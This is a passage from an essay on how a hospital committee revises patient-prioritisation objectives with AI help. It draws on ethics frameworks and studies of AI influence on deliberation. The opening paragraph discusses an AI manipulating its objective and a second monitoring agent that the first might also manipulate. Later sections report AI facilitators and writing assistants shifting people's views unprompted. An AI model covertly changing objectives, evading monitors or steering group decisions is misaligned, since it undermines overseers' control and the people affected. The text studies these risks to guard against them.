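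To keep the AI from manipulating the objective, Dutta and colleagues suggest training it to follow rules, such as clearly communicating any change to the objective. They also propose a second AI agent that monitors the first and alerts the expert to unannounced changes. If the expert's preferences conflict with the system's, the expert's should prevail. These precautions are sensible, but the paper is a proposal, and it simply assumes that the first agent can't manipulate the second. It is also designed for a single expert. On a committee, the system should estimate each member's weights separately, since an average can hide what individuals want, and show each member their own weights. The system should use a new weight only after the committee has entered it in the log.

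### Keeping a lasting record

A log of changes is useful only if people can also find the current objectives. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, argue that AI systems at work usually have a person's request but not the reason for it. They propose a permanent record of goals that both people and AI systems can consult. Each goal in the record has answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. The answer to "why" links the goal to the broader goals it serves, and the answer to "how" links it to the steps below it. The committee connected means to ends in a similar way when it drew up its list, by asking why objectives mattered.

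The record would also include each goal's history and show whether a person stated the goal or the AI inferred it, and whether anyone has endorsed it. This distinction matters because goals concern the future, but an AI infers them from documents and past actions. A system that read the hospital's records might infer that the committee wants to please patients who phone often. Molinaro and colleagues propose that the AI offer such guesses for people to correct. They also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on equally relevant and better-worded goals from an AI.

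With such a record, an AI that summarises comments for the committee could look up the current objectives and keep remarks about lost pay separate from remarks about distress without being told again. If it is unsure which objective a request serves, and the answer would change what it does, it should ask.

Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, and it has some weaknesses. Someone has to keep the record up to date, and a system that asks people to confirm every small change will soon annoy them. Managers could use it to monitor staff. On the hospital committee, a patient might not want to show his surgeon every change he has made to his weights. Molinaro and colleagues point out that an AI system can have an accurate record of a goal and still act against it, which is another reason to run the test cases.

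### The case for fixing objectives in advance

All of this makes revision easier, but there are good arguments for making it harder. One is that people who choose criteria after seeing the scores can choose the winner. When the chair shows the committee that A and B tie at 70 points on the gap, a member who wants A knows she has to say 69 or less. She doesn't need to lie, since people are rarely sure of such numbers and can easily find reasons for the one that suits them.

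A manager who preferred A could use a subtler method and propose D as a harmless extra option. With 100 points on emergency admissions and 40 on staff hours, D can't beat A, whatever the gap is worth. But adding D while the gap stays at 90 points makes A win. The other members would see no change to any objective or weight.

The other main argument is that people need stable rules. The man with the bad hip may have arranged time off work and help at home because the hospital told him to expect surgery in March. Planners need weeks to learn a new procedure. If the hospital changes its measure of harm every few months, it can't tell whether patients are doing better than last year. And if a committee may rewrite its objectives after each disappointing result, nobody can hold it to account for failing to meet them.

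These arguments are strong after a decision, when patients and staff rely on it, but weaker while a committee is still learning what its objectives mean. A rule against revision would have required the student in the admissions study to keep considering awards she no longer thought relevant, and it would make the hospital keep counting emergency admissions after the day clinic had made them misleading. Seeing results helps people understand their objectives, but it also tempts them to change those objectives to get the results they want. The committee can't remove this temptation completely, but it can limit it in several ways.

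The chair can hide the total scores while members set their weights. Swing weighting needs only the best and worst result for each objective, so the chair can show those without saying which setting produces them. To let members learn from cases, the chair can show how a weight affects a few test patients without revealing which setting leads overall. Hiding this information works less well with only three settings, because the manager probably knows which one saves staff time. The members also have to see the totals eventually. If someone then wants to change a weight, the log should record that they had seen the scores.

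The committee can also limit the number of rounds, perhaps allowing one revision after the members see the totals and another after the trial on last year's list. Without a limit, the members with the most free time and patience, who are unlikely to be the patients in pain, can keep reopening the question until the others give in. A limit may cut off a good argument that comes late, so the chair should note any such argument for the next review.

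Finally, the committee can set a date after which any change needs a formal vote, with perhaps four of the six members in favour. Before that date, anyone can propose a change and the group can adopt it by agreement. Afterwards, the analyst may still correct an accident like the one with option D if every member confirms the old exchange rate. Otherwise, the correction counts as a change and goes to a vote. A safety problem can't wait for a meeting, so any member should be able to pause the tool. Pausing it returns the hospital to its previous way of ordering patients but does not alter the objectives. A new rule should apply only to patients who do not yet have an operation date, unless delay would put someone else in danger.

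## Justifying a revision and checking the AI's influence

Suppose the committee finds that the data on the man who can't walk were right, and that he ranked low because the committee had given pain no weight. Its members now want to add the objective "reduce pain that prevents work or sleep". A woman who drops down the list as a result could read the whole entry in the revision log and still ask whether the reason was good, and whether it came from the committee or its AI system.

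Groups also change their objectives in ways that involve little or no reasoning.

| What happened | At the hospital | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The AI's summaries start to say "comfort" where members said "pain", and members pick up the word | Ask when the group decided on the change |
| Bargaining | The surgeons accept the pain objective in return for the patients' support on how to measure damage | Ask whether they would keep it if the deal fell through |
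| Rationalisation | The manager supports it after seeing that it favours the setting she already wanted | Ask whether she would keep it if it favoured another setting |
| Manipulation | The tool shows members only the most moving stories of patients in pain | Tell them how the tool chose the stories, then ask again |

Most of these checks remove the suspected cause and test whether people still support the objective. Bargaining is not always wrong, since people with conflicting interests may have no better way to reach agreement, but the committee should log it as a bargain. A bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong either. The manager may have found a sound reason while looking for a convenient one, so the committee also needs standards for judging the reason itself.

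### Fit with cases, principles and background beliefs

One standard is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start from judgements about particular cases that they make calmly, with good information and no personal stake. They look for principles that would explain those judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep. In the "wide" version, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed, their background beliefs about people and institutions also have to fit. The committee could test its pain objective like this:

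1. The members are sure that the man who can't walk should not wait behind patients with mild symptoms. Their old objectives conflict with that judgement, so they add the new one.
2. Patient 2 holds that nobody should move up the list by complaining more. Counting reported pain might reward complaints. The hospital therefore sends every patient the same questions and has a clinician check the answers.
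3. A member brings up a retired widow who sleeps well but can't dress or cook because of her shoulder. Under the new wording her pain counts for nothing, since she has no job. The committee changes it to "pain that prevents sleep, work or everyday tasks".
4. The surgeons believe that patients' reports of pain are too unreliable to rank people by. The analyst asks some patients the same questions a week apart. If their answers differ widely although their condition has not changed, the objective needs a better measure or less weight.

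People who are rationalising usually stop at the first step. The later steps test the objective, because any of them could have led the committee to drop it.

The best-known objection, pressed by the philosopher Richard Brandt, is that prejudices can be perfectly consistent with one another and still be prejudices. The six members might agree about every case because they all picture the same kind of patient, and so overlook people whose pain doctors tend to doubt. Defenders answer that the wide version can expose such prejudices. If research shows that doctors underrate some patients' pain, that finding counts against any judgement that relies on doctors' impressions. This answer seems right, but it works only if someone brings the research to the meeting. Whoever picks the cases, or an AI system that invents them, also has a lot of power over what the members conclude. The committee should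 therefore take some of its cases from people whom the change would leave worse off.

### Reasons that the losers could accept

Even a perfect fit would exist only among six people, and the woman who moves down the list is not one of them. Daniels also worked on this problem, with the psychiatrist James Sabin. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) explain in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that he came to believe theories of justice are too general to settle real disputes over treatment. Reasonable people will go on disagreeing, so those who lose need grounds to accept the authority of whoever decided. Daniels and Sabin's "accountability for reasonableness" sets four conditions for providing those grounds.

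| Condition | What it requires | For the pain objective |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anyone can see the decision and the reasons for it | The hospital publishes the objective, its weight and the arguments, including the surgeons' doubts |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can agree that the reasons bear on the question | "Pain can stop someone from living normally" qualifies, but "it makes our favourite setting win" does not |
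| Revision and appeal | People can challenge the decision, and the group can change it | The woman can dispute both her own score and the objective |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other three conditions hold | The hospital board checks twice a year that appeals received answers |

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, defines fair-minded people as those who seek to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Critics object that this still doesn't identify which reasons are relevant. Battisti and Mannelli (2025), in *Who decides who goes first?*, suggest that, at minimum, a reason should be general and impartial, rest on stated assumptions, contain no fallacy and not contradict the evidence. Both the surgeons' case for putting damage first and the patients' case for counting pain would meet this standard. The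 framework doesn't determine which should prevail, and Daniels and Sabin did not design it to. It would rule out the manager's convenience as a public reason, which reflective equilibrium might not.

#### What studies of real decisions found

Researchers have often used the four conditions to assess health care decisions. In *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, Bruni, Laupacis and colleagues (2007) studied a strategy that Ontario began in 2004 to shorten waits for cancer surgery, heart procedures, cataract surgery, joint replacements and scans. They interviewed 28 people and read more than 25 documents. The strategy's leaders published each expert panel's report within ten working days and posted waiting times on a public website, but they never published how or why they made particular decisions. The interviews revealed eight considerations, such as hospitals' capacity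 and equity between regions, but nobody could tell how much each had counted. One interviewee thought the five areas "came off the top of somebody's head". Bruni and colleagues judged that the strategy partly met three of the conditions and failed the one on appeals.

Hospitals did worse in *Setting healthcare priorities in hospitals*, a 2014 review by Barasa, Molyneux and colleagues. Every reviewed study that applied the framework found that the relevance condition was not met, often because lobbying and personal relationships influenced decisions. At a Ugandan hospital, the children's department received almost 40% of emergencies, yet surgery got higher priority because it had more prestige and its managers lobbied better. Only four of 12 studies found a formal way to appeal. In the other eight, dissatisfied staff went straight to the chief executive, an option that few patients would have.

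An appeal also needs a definite decision to challenge. *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* reports that political leaders in Kenya did not adopt the list of treatments an official panel had proposed. A participant said this left people with nothing to appeal.

These studies show how far organisations fall short of the conditions, but not whether meeting them leads to better decisions or wins over the people who lose. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* assessed an Israeli national committee as it stood in 1999, 2010 and 2019. The committee had stable public support, mainly because people saw it as professional, objective and transparent, although no statute obliged it to publish its decisions or reasons. This suggests that public support depends only loosely on meeting the conditions, and that an organisation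 can earn trust through what it does voluntarily. The hospital would still be wise to write its duties down, since a new chair might end the voluntary practices.

### When a majority accepts each reason but rejects the objective

Publishing reasons is harder when the members' reasons differ. Suppose only a surgeon, the manager and Patient 2 attend the meeting, and all three agree that the hospital should adopt the pain objective if and only if two premises are true.

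| Member | Severe pain is a harm that the list should reduce | The hospital can measure it fairly | Adopt the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon | Yes | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member is consistent, but the group, voting by majority, accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to groups in general and called it the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid it if the rule settles every proposition, accepts any consistent set of views, treats members equally, and decides each proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

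The group can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or vote only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises gives the hospital reasons that it can publish and apply to later cases, but the hospital then adopts an objective that two of the three members oppose. It also tempts the surgeon to vote dishonestly, because if the surgeon denies that severe pain matters, the first premise fails by two votes to one and so does the objective. Voting on the conclusion respects what most members want, but the hospital would have to tell patients that it will ignore pain even though pain matters and the hospital can measure it.

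Accountability for reasonableness favours voting on the premises, because people can't challenge reasons that a group doesn't have. In this case, though, the group should first investigate the second premise. If the repeated questionnaire convinces the surgeon that the hospital can measure pain fairly, the objective passes whether the group votes on the premises or on the objective itself. It fails under both methods if the results convince the manager that the hospital can't.

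An AI system can easily hide the problem. If it polled members on each argument and drafted a statement from the majority positions, it would report that this group supports the objective. The chair should always ask members a separate question about the conclusion.

### Influence through reasons and by other routes

An AI system can influence a group by giving it reasons. If it cites a study showing that patients recover less well after long periods of pain, members can read the study, dispute it and explain it to others. An AI can also influence them through framing (writing "agony" or "discomfort"), order (listing pain first) or omission (leaving out how hard pain is to measure). Members can't easily respond to these influences when nobody has put them into words. The two kinds of influence overlap, because an AI that gives true and relevant reasons for only one side is also influencing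 people by omission. A rough test is whether the AI's influence would persist if members knew exactly how it came about.

In an experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed mock search results pages on publicly debated issues to 2,004 people. Some pages included an AI summary that took a side, and people who saw one reported attitudes closer to its position than people who saw none. The shift in attitudes was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle, but position made no such difference to which policies people supported. The effect on attitudes is a reason for a committee to put the AI's summary after members' own statements in the briefing papers.

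Writing aids can change people's views while they feel they are expressing their own. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), earlier experiments found that biased writing assistants shifted both the opinions people wrote and the attitudes they held afterwards. The paper examines how this happens, using an assistant whose suggested sentence endings take a definite position on whether social media is good for society. It also warns that apparently neutral models carry systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to select which examples and arguments to suggest. A patient who accepts such suggestions while writing a minority statement may end up with a slightly different minority view.

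#### A facilitator that moved money

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a committee. In the main study, 675 people in 225 groups of three discussed how to divide a real donation budget among charities. Each group had three five-minute text discussions, each about three different charities. One discussion had no AI, one had an AI that summarised, and one had an AI that asked questions when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the donations.

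| Per discussion | No AI | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words written by the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no AI | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither AI significantly increased agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed closely. But both changed how much money one charity received, although nobody had told them to favour or oppose it. An evaluator who measured only agreement would have missed this. Participants preferred having an AI, often because they felt it included everyone, but the number of messages each person sent remained about as unequal as before. They also reported trusting the process more in the discussions where the AI was changing the result.

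Parisi and colleagues suggest, based on the transcripts, that the AIs made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. Repetition doesn't easily explain the whole effect, since the questioning AI had the larger effect and summarising was not its main job. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so the size of the shift needs to be confirmed in a new sample. AI also doesn't always move groups. In the Korean experiment with seniors and juniors, groups mostly followed the seniors whether or not an AI argued against them.

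#### Agreement that discourages scrutiny

People may scrutinize an AI's answer least when it agrees with them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI was biased, so some of its agreement was not evidence that the participant was right. Judging faces is very different from judging objectives, and people naturally see little reason to reconsider when someone agrees with them, but this is a problem if the AI agrees for a bad reason.

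The November 2026 study by Park and colleagues included such an adviser, which matched people's decision but not their reasons. For example, it recommended that someone who cares more about friends than success go to a friend's birthday party because reliability is good for one's reputation. Participants chose this adviser 29% of the time and the one that matched both their decision and their reasons 31% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the advice supported the decision their values favored, people showed no clear preference for an adviser that shared those values.

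The study measured which adviser people would consult, so it can't show whether anyone adopted the wrong reasons. It does suggest that committee members might not object to wrong reasons. Suppose the AI drafts the log entry for the pain objective and gives as the reason that patients in severe pain phone often and take up staff time. Patient 2 likes the conclusion and approves the entry. A year later the hospital automates its phone line, and the manager points out that the recorded reason no longer applies. Members should therefore approve the reason and the objective separately.

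### Four tests for the committee

The committee can check its own work for AI influence. It should decide in advance what result would worry it, such as a change of more than ten places for any of its 30 test patients.

To check the AI's influence, a member answers the questions again with a different model or different wording, and the analyst compares how the two sets of answers would order the test patients. Answers also vary from day to day, so a few members should repeat the original interview unchanged to show how much variation is normal. If a new wording changes the order much more than this normal variation, the wording is probably influencing the answers. Two models that produce the same order may still share a bias.

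**Run some groups without AI.** This is the strongest test, but one committee can't do it alone. The number of groups depends on d, the average effect divided by the typical spread of the differences. If every group works once with the AI and once without it, a standard formula like the one that Parisi and colleagues used gives:

```
groups needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²
```

With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 13 groups to detect a large effect (d = 0.8) and about 218 to detect a small one (d = 0.19). A national health service or the company that sells the tool could run such a trial. It should compare what the groups decided as well as how much they agreed.

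One check is to have each member defend the objective without AI or notes. The member explains to someone who would lose by the objective why the hospital should adopt it, and answers the best objection. A member who can do this has at least understood the reasons, wherever they came from. Some people with good reasons are poor speakers, so a patient should be able to do it in writing or with a friend's help.

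Members answer the original questions again weeks later, before they see their earlier answers. Support that has faded by then may have depended on the AI's phrasing or the mood of the meeting. But members may also have learned something since, so the chair should ask anyone who has changed their mind why.

Passing all four tests would show that the objective doesn't depend on a single model, wording or session, and that members can give their own reasons for it. It would not prove that the AI had no influence.

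### Tracing each clause to its source

If a test does suggest influence, the committee needs to know which words came from whom. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani proposes recording this for every clause of an AI-drafted statement. The software divides the statement into clauses and scores how closely each one resembles each participant's contribution. Resemblance doesn't prove that a contribution had any effect, so the software also removes a contribution and has the AI write the statement again. If the clause about everyday tasks disappears when Patient 2's remarks are removed, those remarks probably led to the clause. The software combines the two kinds of evidence into a level of confidence.

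The committee could use the same procedure to find out what the AI added. If the analyst removes every remark about pain and the draft still has a clause on pain, the model supplied it. The clause may still be right, but a member should have to propose it for it to stay in. Since a model may write something different each time, the analyst should repeat the test several times.

Participants can then challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Zaghouani would allow each person three challenges a round, with extra ones for members of small opinion groups. The AI would offer two or three alternative wordings. In his invented example, 12 of 200 people discussing transport want wheelchair-accessible vehicles, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 objects and picks a more specific clause. Before the statement takes effect, a random group of participants reviews it, the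 AI revises it and everyone votes. The draft must also name the remaining conflicts.

Nobody has tested this system as a whole. The paper reports no implementation or results, and the scores in its example are only illustrative. It outlines a trial with about 750 people, estimated to cost $11,000 to $15,000, which would include versions without the source links or the right to challenge. Until someone runs the trial, nobody will know whether the links increase trust or just add work. Zaghouani also warns that detailed attribution may make people less candid. With only six members, everyone would know who had said that surgeons don't listen, so the committee might keep the links private and let each member check only their own.

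### Tools that exercise or replace people's skills

Human approval means little if the people who approve a text could not have argued for it. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the democracy organisation DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that deliberation is valuable partly because it trains people in seven skills, or "muscles": self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They use the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill after they lose the tool, as people trained on an abacus keep their arithmetic, and competitive if the skill declines.

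At assemblies in Japan, members use an app called Cartographer after an expert has spoken. It asks each person what they think and what they don't yet understand, and members at each table review the answers together before the discussion. A competitive version of the same technology would infer people's opinions from their age and background instead of asking them.

Chwalisz and colleagues accept some automation. Automating transcription and translation takes away almost no practice. Automating a first summary takes away some, but the loss may be worth it when time is short. They think that handing over the sensemaking itself removes what makes the exercise deliberation.

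Krakauer's distinction is testable, because researchers can take a tool away and see what people can still do. Nobody has done this for many of these tools, and Chwalisz and colleagues say that they have to reason deductively about the likely effects. The AI reflector experiment comes closest, since groups discussed better after the AI was removed, but this was only minutes later. The claim that decisions are more legitimate when people exercise these skills is also a hypothesis.

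Chwalisz and colleagues offer no general answer to a case they concede is difficult, in which a tool gives a better recommendation that people understand but could not have produced themselves. This committee has a practical reason to do most of the thinking itself, even if, as a hospital manager might argue, its job is to produce a fair waiting list and civic training is someone else's. Its members will have to answer appeals and review the objectives in six months, and if the AI did most of the thinking, they will have to rely on it to explain what they meant.

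### Who may authorise the change

Battisti and Mannelli ask who should set, rather than apply, the criteria for choosing between patients. They reject leaving this to the treating doctor because different doctors might treat similar patients differently. A team of doctors would be more consistent but lacks the legal and ethical expertise to justify its criteria. A mixed team of experts has that expertise but no mandate to settle disagreements about values, for which no generally accepted method exists. They conclude that a political representative, either elected or appointed by elected officials, should set the criteria with advice from the experts. They add that politicians already divide money between health and education, a decision that depends just as much on values.

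A politician couldn't practically approve every weight at every hospital. Hutton Ferris and Kniess also prefer that elected officials make the final decision where possible, but they would leave small questions to administrators, and they admit that the boundary is unclear. They also explain that, on Daniels's view, members of the public can't make a decision legitimate by representing others, because nobody elected them and nobody can recall them. Patient 2 can tell the committee what waiting is like, but he can't consent for the other patients.

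A reasonable division of responsibility follows from this. The analyst may correct data, and the committee may change how it measures an existing objective. Adding a new kind of harm changes what the list is for, so the committee should recommend the pain objective and the hospital board should authorise it, provided the board answers to an elected government. Surgeons apply the rule and record any exceptions. The AI system may suggest changes but may not make them.

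Most people on the list will have taken no part in any of this. In Ontario, the great majority of those whom Bruni and colleagues interviewed did not regard the lack of public participation as a shortcoming, and many thought that the public was biased or that the decisions were too technical. Others pointed out that only patients can say what waiting does to them. The hospital can't invite everyone to deliberate, but it does owe them an explanation and a chance to object. The woman who moved down might receive this letter, in a language she reads:

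> You have moved from 40th to 52nd place because we now count severe pain as well as the risk of lasting damage. Some members of our committee opposed this change, and their reasons are on our website. If your condition has changed, please phone us today. If you think the rule is wrong, write to the board, which can change it and will answer you within 30 days.

Someone who did not propose the rule should hear her appeal. If she wins, the board should look for other patients in the same position and move them too, including those who never wrote. Otherwise the appeals would mostly help people who complain, which is the unfairness Patient 2 has worried about from the start.
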